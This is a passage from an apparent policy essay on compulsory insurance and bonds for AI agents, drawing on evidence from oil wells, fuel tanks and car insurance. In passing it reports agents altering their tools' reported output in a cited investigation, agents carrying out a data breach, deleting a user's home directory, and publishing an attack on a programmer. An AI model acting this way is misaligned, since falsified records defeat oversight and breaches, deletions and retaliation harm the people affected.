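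When the underwriter charged only the loss it expected, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. Adding 10% to the premium made it solvent. Doubling the premium reduced the share of jobs with cover to 13%, and average losses fell by only 24%. Requiring collateral also cut the number of failures by 12% to 23% in these runs, because some services refused to post it and their jobs did not go ahead.

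In one simulation, the underwriter failed to notice any risk, so its formula set the premium at zero. Customers took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost more than $67,000. Popular, cheap cover may therefore be a sign that an insurer is about to fail, so a regulator would need to check the insurer's finances as well as its certificates.

The scheme works best when a receipt can prove what happened. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to price defamation, biased answers, invasion of privacy or psychological harm. The scheme also does not help outsiders such as the hinge supplier.

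### Paying claims from tamper-resistant records

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, take a different approach. (The two papers have different lead authors with the same surname.) Under their scheme, a developer promises that its agent will not break certain rules, and customers can claim a fixed payment if it does. Suppose the developer of the furniture maker's agent promises that it will never place an order above $25,000 without approval:

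1. The developer turns the promise into a rule that a computer can check. It sets a payment of $5,000 per violation and deposits $50,000 on a blockchain. It also records a digital fingerprint of the rule there, so that it cannot quietly change the rule later.
2. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools, along with any approval from the customer. After each record, it sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log. It also places fingerprints on the blockchain at intervals.
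3. The agent orders $40,000 of walnut veneer without approval. The furniture maker files a claim and puts down a small deposit.
4. The developer has three days to give the full log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the rule, the furniture maker receives $5,000 and its deposit. It also wins if the log is missing or someone has altered it. If the agent kept the rule, the developer keeps the deposit.

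Like Yao's proposal for courts, the rule on missing logs gives the developer a strong reason to preserve logs. But agents may alter the records. An investigation of the Hugging Face breach by the evaluator METR, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed.

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on three sets of agent tasks. In 709 runs, an agent broke a rule or an attack succeeded, and the system detected 63.6% of these runs. Detection rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed two of the test setups to record approvals and other details in a standard form.

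| Test | Violations | Detected at first | Detected with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, where attackers try to mislead agents | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, on airline and retail customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench, on office work | 8 | 38% | 38% |

Detection was best in AgentDojo, where the forbidden actions were easy to define. Customer service was harder because customers gave their approval in ordinary conversation, which the rules could not parse. The results for office work rest on only eight violations. In the customer service and office tests, three language models voted on whether an agent had broken a rule. Their verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 27 of 30 sampled customer service runs and 24 of 30 office runs.

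Even with better records, the system also flagged 7.4% of the runs without a violation. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, but the system flagged the email because the address was not on the approved list. Such errors would matter more in everyday use, where violations are probably rarer than in these tests. If 100 of every 10,000 sessions contained a violation, the system would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 730 other sessions. If customers filed a claim for every flagged session, about nine in ten claims would be unfounded but still be paid.

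Blockchain fees are less than one cent per session, and the time overhead is under 0.08 seconds per action. A small developer could afford the fees more easily than the deposit.

The scheme is less like insurance than its name suggests. The $5,000 payment is not based on the furniture maker's $40,000 loss. The $50,000 deposit covers ten claims, so if a faulty update made the agent break its promise to 500 furniture makers, 490 would have to wait until someone added money to it. A dishonest developer could also make its own agent break the rule and claim the deposit before real customers did.

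Many harms would fall entirely outside the rules. Hua and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a user's home directory with a single command. A rule could have required approval for the command but could not have determined which files it would delete. In another case, an agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, and no simple rule can decide whether an article is defamatory. Only a registered participant in the session can make a claim, so outsiders have no protection here either.

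The records would be more useful to a regulator than the automatic payments. A law could require insured developers to keep such records and let an insurer or court decide what the victim lost.

### Agents beyond the gatekeepers' reach

Anyone can download an openly released model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent on a home computer. No cloud host or app store is then in a position to ask for proof of insurance. Chan and colleagues caution that checks on developers and cloud companies may not work if many people modify and run their own agents. If such an agent uses its owner's browser and bank card, it will look like an ordinary customer to a shop. A law could make the owner responsible, but many owners would have neither insurance nor enough money to pay for serious harm.

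A country can more easily enforce the requirement against foreign companies that want to do business there. Payment networks and large platforms could ask every agent for a certificate, as ports do with tankers. Because an agent may deal with companies on several continents in one day, Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognize one another's registered agents if they meet minimum standards. Mutual recognition becomes a problem if one country approves weak insurers. Under the tanker convention, a member country that doubts an insurer's finances may request a consultation with the state that issued the certificate, but must otherwise accept the certificate. Certificate checks also miss an agent that breaks into another company's system, because it never has to show a certificate to anyone.

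When agents hire other agents, whoever is harmed might not be able to identify any of the companies involved. For example, the furniture maker's agent might hire a shipping agent, which hires a customs agent, which files the wrong form and gets another importer's goods seized. Xu's design would make identification harder, because its agents issue their own identities and need no human sponsor. A blockchain contract would hold the customs agent's fee until the agent proved it had finished the job, but this would not compensate the importer.

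The tanker convention deals with long chains of responsibility through exclusive liability, which means victims claim from the ship's registered owner and generally not from the crew, the pilot or a company that has hired the ship. Comité Maritime International (2002), an association of maritime lawyers, explains that compulsory insurance and direct claims against the insurer make it unnecessary to hold the ship's managers and operators liable too. A law for agents could likewise make the registered party behind the first agent liable for every agent further down the chain. That party would then have a reason to let its agent hire only agents with their own cover.

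### When an insurer or a self-insured company does not pay

Victims of a tanker spill can claim directly from the insurer, even if the owner is bankrupt. The insurer can rely on the convention's liability limits and on most defenses the owner would have had, and it can refuse to pay if the owner caused the damage through wilful misconduct. But it cannot use other arguments that would work only against the owner, such as an unpaid premium or a false statement on the application. A similar rule would be valuable for AI agents. Without it, an insurer might refuse to pay a victim because the developer had misdescribed its safeguards.

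A right to claim directly does not guarantee quick payment. The Alfa 1's insurer had certified the ship's cover to the port authority in Piraeus, but the dispute after the sinking reached the Supreme Court on the insurer's appeal. A law for AI agents could set a deadline for paying undisputed claims and require interest on late payments.

An insurer may also be unable to pay. US states have guaranty funds that pay some claims when a licensed insurer fails, but these funds usually exclude surplus lines insurers, which may provide much of the cover for AI agents. A law that accepted surplus lines policies would need either strict financial requirements for those insurers or another fund to pay claims if they fail.

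Self-insured companies are harder to monitor, because the event that leads to claims can also leave the company unable to pay them. Suppose a developer qualifies with a net worth of $30 million, and a faulty update then causes $20 million in losses. Its customers leave, investors refuse to put in more money, and by the time its annual accounts reach the regulator, it has $5 million left. The regulator can withdraw its approval, but the developer can no longer cover most of the victims' losses.

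To prevent this, a regulator could require quarterly accounts and a net worth several times the required amount. A company whose net worth fell below that level would have to buy insurance or provide a bank guarantee while it could still get either. Under the tanker convention, the sums that an insurer or bank provides can be used only for pollution claims, so the shipowner's other creditors cannot take them. A law for agents could require self-insured companies to keep at least part of their security in a similarly protected account.

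### A fund for victims of uninsured agents

However well a regulator enforces the rules, some agents will have no cover and some will be impossible to trace. Britain has the same problem with cars. Its Motor Insurers' Bureau, founded in 1946, compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Every motor insurer must belong to the bureau and help fund it, and the bureau can try to recover its payments from uninsured drivers.

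A similar bureau for AI agents could collect contributions from insurers and self-insured companies and use them to pay people harmed by an agent running on a home computer, by an agent whose insurer had failed, or by one that nobody could trace. Unlike Haykel's no-fault fund, it would pay only where the law would have held someone liable.

The cost of a compensation fund for agents depends on how many are uninsured. If uninsured agents cause a tenth of all losses, insured companies have to pay about 11% more in claims to cover them. If they cause half, insured companies pay twice as much, and more of them have a reason to drop their insurance. British police can check a car's plate against a database of insured vehicles, which helps keep the number of uninsured drivers down. A fund for agents would depend on a similar working register, so the register should come first.

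False claims would be a greater problem with agents than with cars. A person could tell their own untraceable agent to delete their files or waste their money, and then report an attack by a stranger's agent. To guard against invented accidents, the Motor Insurers' Bureau generally pays for property damage from an untraced vehicle only if someone also suffered a significant injury. That test would exclude nearly all the harm that software agents cause. A fund for agents would need another safeguard, such as requiring records from an independent company that show what the agent did. It could start by covering individuals and small businesses, and cap the payment for each claim.

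## Do insurance and bond requirements make activities safer?

No jurisdiction has a financial security requirement specifically for AI agents, so nobody has measured the effect of one. Economists have measured the effects of similar rules on oil drillers, owners of fuel tanks and motorists. Pollution from drilling and fuel tanks fell, but compulsory car insurance may have increased road deaths.

### Bonds for oil and gas wells

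When an oil or gas well stops being profitable, its operator has to plug it so that oil, gas and salty water don't leak out. Plugging brings in no money, so an operator with few assets has a reason to go bankrupt and leave the well unplugged. Regulators call a well with no surviving owner an orphan well.

From 1991, Texas required bonds from only some oil and gas operators. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all of them, and each had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered start to compare operators that already had to have a bond with those that did not yet need one.

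Small operators left the industry in large numbers. The table shows the share that left in each year, counted from March.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002, when bonds became compulsory | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest fifth of operators earned less than about $27,000 a year in revenue, so even a modest bond premium could make them unprofitable. Their better wells mostly kept producing under new owners. Among the smaller operators, 12.8% of the high-quality leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in neighboring years. Most of the production that small operators gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records, though some high-cost production ended.

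Operators that left also abandoned fewer wells. Boomhower counted about 16 new orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 afterward. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, and violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, so these drillers would have paid the most.

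Boomhower compared the results with neighboring Louisiana to check whether something else had affected the whole industry at the time. The changes in exits and orphan wells were about the same in this comparison, but the fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%. The blowout result is the least certain, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators. The comparison also starts when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply.

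The bonds reduced the problem but did not end it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, puts the cost of plugging and cleaning them up at a record $202 million.

One likely reason is that the bonds are small. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* explains that an operator with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, under a scale last revised in 1991. For an operator with ten wells, that was only $2,500 per well.

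Operators can also sell old wells to companies with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. Wells that changed hands produced similar amounts in later years, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

### Private insurance for fuel tanks

US rules issued in 1988 required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners could buy insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 per tank a year, and got most of their money from fuel taxes.

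By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change. Because owners in all three states needed cover throughout, the study tests whether private pricing prevents more leaks than a flat fee, but not whether requiring cover prevents more leaks than requiring none.

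Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. One insurer's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one, but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 5% a year. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the same fee for either tank.

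| State | How owners paid for leaks after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But the number of leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that this larger drop meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

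That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and had more room to reduce them. If its leak rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.50 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. By that measure, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

Yin and colleagues think owners with private insurance are unlikely to have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Owners who failed to report a suspected leak faced fines of $11,000 a day, state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of tanks a year in Michigan and Illinois, and buyers normally tested a site before purchase. Differences in closure rates do not explain the result either, because the two states lost nearly the same share of their active sites. Michigan's owners must have replaced or maintained their tanks better, or closed the leakiest sites first.

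The comparison suggests that a compensation fund for AI agents, such as the one Haykel describes, would prevent more harm if it charged risky developers more.

### Compulsory car insurance

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states adopted compulsory car insurance. To isolate the effect of compulsory insurance, it excluded states and years with no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue one another.

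Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia then used the timing of these laws to estimate how newly insured drivers affected road deaths. Deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers. The two estimates imply that a typical law increased deaths by about 5%.

The direct evidence on the laws is less clear. Deaths were slightly lower under compulsory insurance over the whole period, but slightly higher when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the years around each law's adoption. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is a reason to treat the 2% estimate cautiously, because it relies on the same laws.

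Moral hazard is a plausible explanation for the increase in deaths. Drivers who bought insurance because the law required it no longer risked their savings in a crash, and insurers at the time could not observe how carefully each customer drove. Drivers who stayed uninsured may have become more careful, because a crash could reveal that they were driving illegally. That would partly offset the moral hazard and may explain why the overall result is unclear.

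Cohen and Dehejia also found that the limits on lawsuits in no-fault states raised deaths by about 6%. They stress that insurance also has clear benefits, because it compensates victims who would otherwise receive little or nothing.

### Did insurers make electricity, cars and anesthesia safer?

Advocates of insurance for AI often cite three historical cases: Underwriters Laboratories, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Closed Claims Project in anesthesia. Insurers contributed to all three, but none of them shows how a law requiring insurance affects safety.

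Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories from the start, so they deserve much of the credit for its tests and certificates. The number of fires the tests prevented is harder to estimate, because wiring rules, building materials and firefighting also improved. Researchers would need to compare otherwise similar products or places with and without the tests to measure the laboratory's effect.

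In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist note that insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action. They say its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But most of that fall happened before the institute existed. US roads had about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921, about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000. Seat belts, federal vehicle standards, safer roads and better emergency care also contributed to the fall after 1959.

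Trout and colleagues say that the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice data to improve practices and contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. The American Society of Anesthesiologists started the project in the mid-1980s. Insurers let doctors study files on finished malpractice claims, and the doctors found that many severe injuries followed breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught.

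The insurers' files were valuable because a single hospital would see few such injuries. But the society had already adopted monitoring standards in 1986, four years before the project published its main study of breathing problems. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood were also becoming more common. The project probably strengthened the case for monitoring, but it does not explain the whole fall in deaths.

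In all three cases, insurers pooled money or information. An insurer acting alone has less reason to fund research that reduces claims. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market could spend $1 million on research that would reduce the whole industry's claims by $5 million. Its own claims would fall by only $500,000, so it would not pay for the research. If every insurer shared the cost, the research would be well worth funding.

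### Can insurers regulate safety?

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) lists seven ways liability insurers can act like regulators: varying prices with risk, choosing customers, designing contracts, managing claims, advising on how to prevent losses, paying for research and working with public regulators. *Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 law article, makes the stronger argument that insurers could regulate better than government in some areas because they are better at gathering and using information.

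Skeptical legal scholars reply that insurers' work is damage control rather than regulation, because it mostly limits a problem that insurance itself creates. A company may take less care once it is insured. If its insurer's inspections restore only half of the lost care, the company is still more dangerous than it was without insurance.

Insurers may also have little reason to do more to make their customers safer. A customer they helped become safer can move to a competitor the next year. If claims fall across the market, competition will eventually push premiums down too. An insurer that knows less about a technology than its customers do also cannot easily tell which precautions are worth requiring.

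Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices in ways that encourage AI companies to reduce their risks (quoted in Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

**Cyber insurance** is the closest test of these arguments, and the evidence is mixed. Trout says insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common.

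Insurers probably sped up its adoption, since a company that refused could lose its cover. But technology companies and regulators were promoting it too. To find out how much insurers contributed, researchers would have to compare breaches at similar companies with and without cyber insurance.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept claims low relative to premiums, but this is weak evidence of better security because insurers can achieve both by raising prices. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims can cut the ratio of claims to premiums from 70% to 50% by charging $140 million, even if its customers suffer as many attacks as before.

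Liability insurers can even make it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Trout describes cases in which lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company under attack, because a written account might help someone prove negligence. This can save the insurer money on a lawsuit but leave the company less able to prevent the next attack.

Trout replies to skeptics that insurance can reduce harm when companies would otherwise have too little reason to be careful. For example, a homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors but has no financial reason to count that benefit, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street does. Trout thinks AI companies similarly neglect harm to others.

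The Texas study supports this argument for small companies, since many operators had been able to leave their cleanup costs to the state. But requiring insurance does not necessarily improve safety, even where people had little incentive to be careful. Many uninsured drivers could not have paid for a serious crash, yet insuring them may have increased deaths.

Insurance could also limit how many risky agents companies run without making each agent safer. Trout adds that premiums rise as a company does more business, so even insurers that cannot judge individual precautions can have this effect.

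Trout recommends disclosure rules and clearer liability so that insurers don't concentrate on legal defense. One precedent is workers' compensation, which made US employers responsible for injuries at work in the 1910s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers, and Trout says injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Employers' own liability, new machinery and changes in the kinds of work people did could also have contributed, so insurers cannot be credited with the whole improvement. The example still suggests that insurers concentrate more on preventing injuries when they have less to gain from arguing over fault.

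### Would the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Insurance and bonds seem to have improved safety most where it was clear who had to pay, insurers could see whether important precautions were taken and charged lower premiums when they were, and harm became apparent soon. Only a few studies support this pattern, and they differ in other ways too, so it is a reasonable guide but isn't proven.

| Condition | Oil and gas wells | Fuel tanks | Cars, 1970–98 | AI agents |
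|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear who must pay | Yes, the operator | Yes, the tank owner | Often depends on fault | Often disputed |
| Visible precautions | Partly, through the operator's record | Yes, such as the tank's age and walls | Mostly not | Some, such as spending limits |
| Premiums that reward care | Yes, for a good record and sound finances | Yes, with up to tenfold differences | Partly, through a driver's past record | A few specialists offer better terms |
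| Harm that surfaces soon | Unplugged wells are easy to find | Usually, through sensors and inspections | Yes | Depends on the mistake |

**Who has to pay** for harm is the weakest point for AI agents. Federal rules required tank owners to clean up leaks, and well operators had to plug their wells. But the hinge supplier may have no claim against the agent's developer, and software contracts often cap what customers can recover. A developer's premium may therefore not reflect the harm its agent causes.

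Some agents have precautions that an insurer can check, just as it can check whether a tank has double walls. For example, software outside the AI model can enforce a spending limit, which keeps working when the developer changes the model. But an insurer cannot see whether an employee reads an agent's payment requests before approving them, much as it cannot see whether a driver is paying attention to the road. Compulsory insurance might therefore lead developers to add spending limits but become less careful about what their insurers cannot see.

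The premium discount for a safeguard would also have to be large enough to cover its cost. Tank insurers knew that old steel corrodes, so they could confidently offer large discounts for better tanks. Insurers of AI agents do not yet know how well most safeguards work, so their discounts may be too small.

Harm from agents may be noticed within seconds or stay hidden for years. PocketOS quickly learned that its database was gone, but a company might not notice for a long time that its purchasing agent pays 4% too much for varnish. Tank owners had to install leak detectors and report leaks promptly. A law for agents could similarly require activity records and incident reports, which would give insurers the information they need to reward careful developers.

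The Texas results might not carry over to AI agents even if all four conditions held. Production there moved to larger companies with better environmental records, but nobody has shown that large agent developers cause less harm per user than small ones. OpenAI is a large developer, and its own agents carried out the Hugging Face breach. If a requirement drove out small developers, more customers would depend on the same few agents, so a single fault could affect more customers.

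Developers might also copy the Texas operators who passed old wells to financially weaker companies. For example, a developer could sell an unprofitable purchasing agent that still has access to customers' accounts to a company with few assets. If the buyer only has to post a small fixed bond, the sale removes most of the money available to pay for harm the agent causes. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the buyer to prove, before the sale, that it has enough cover for the agent's existing users.
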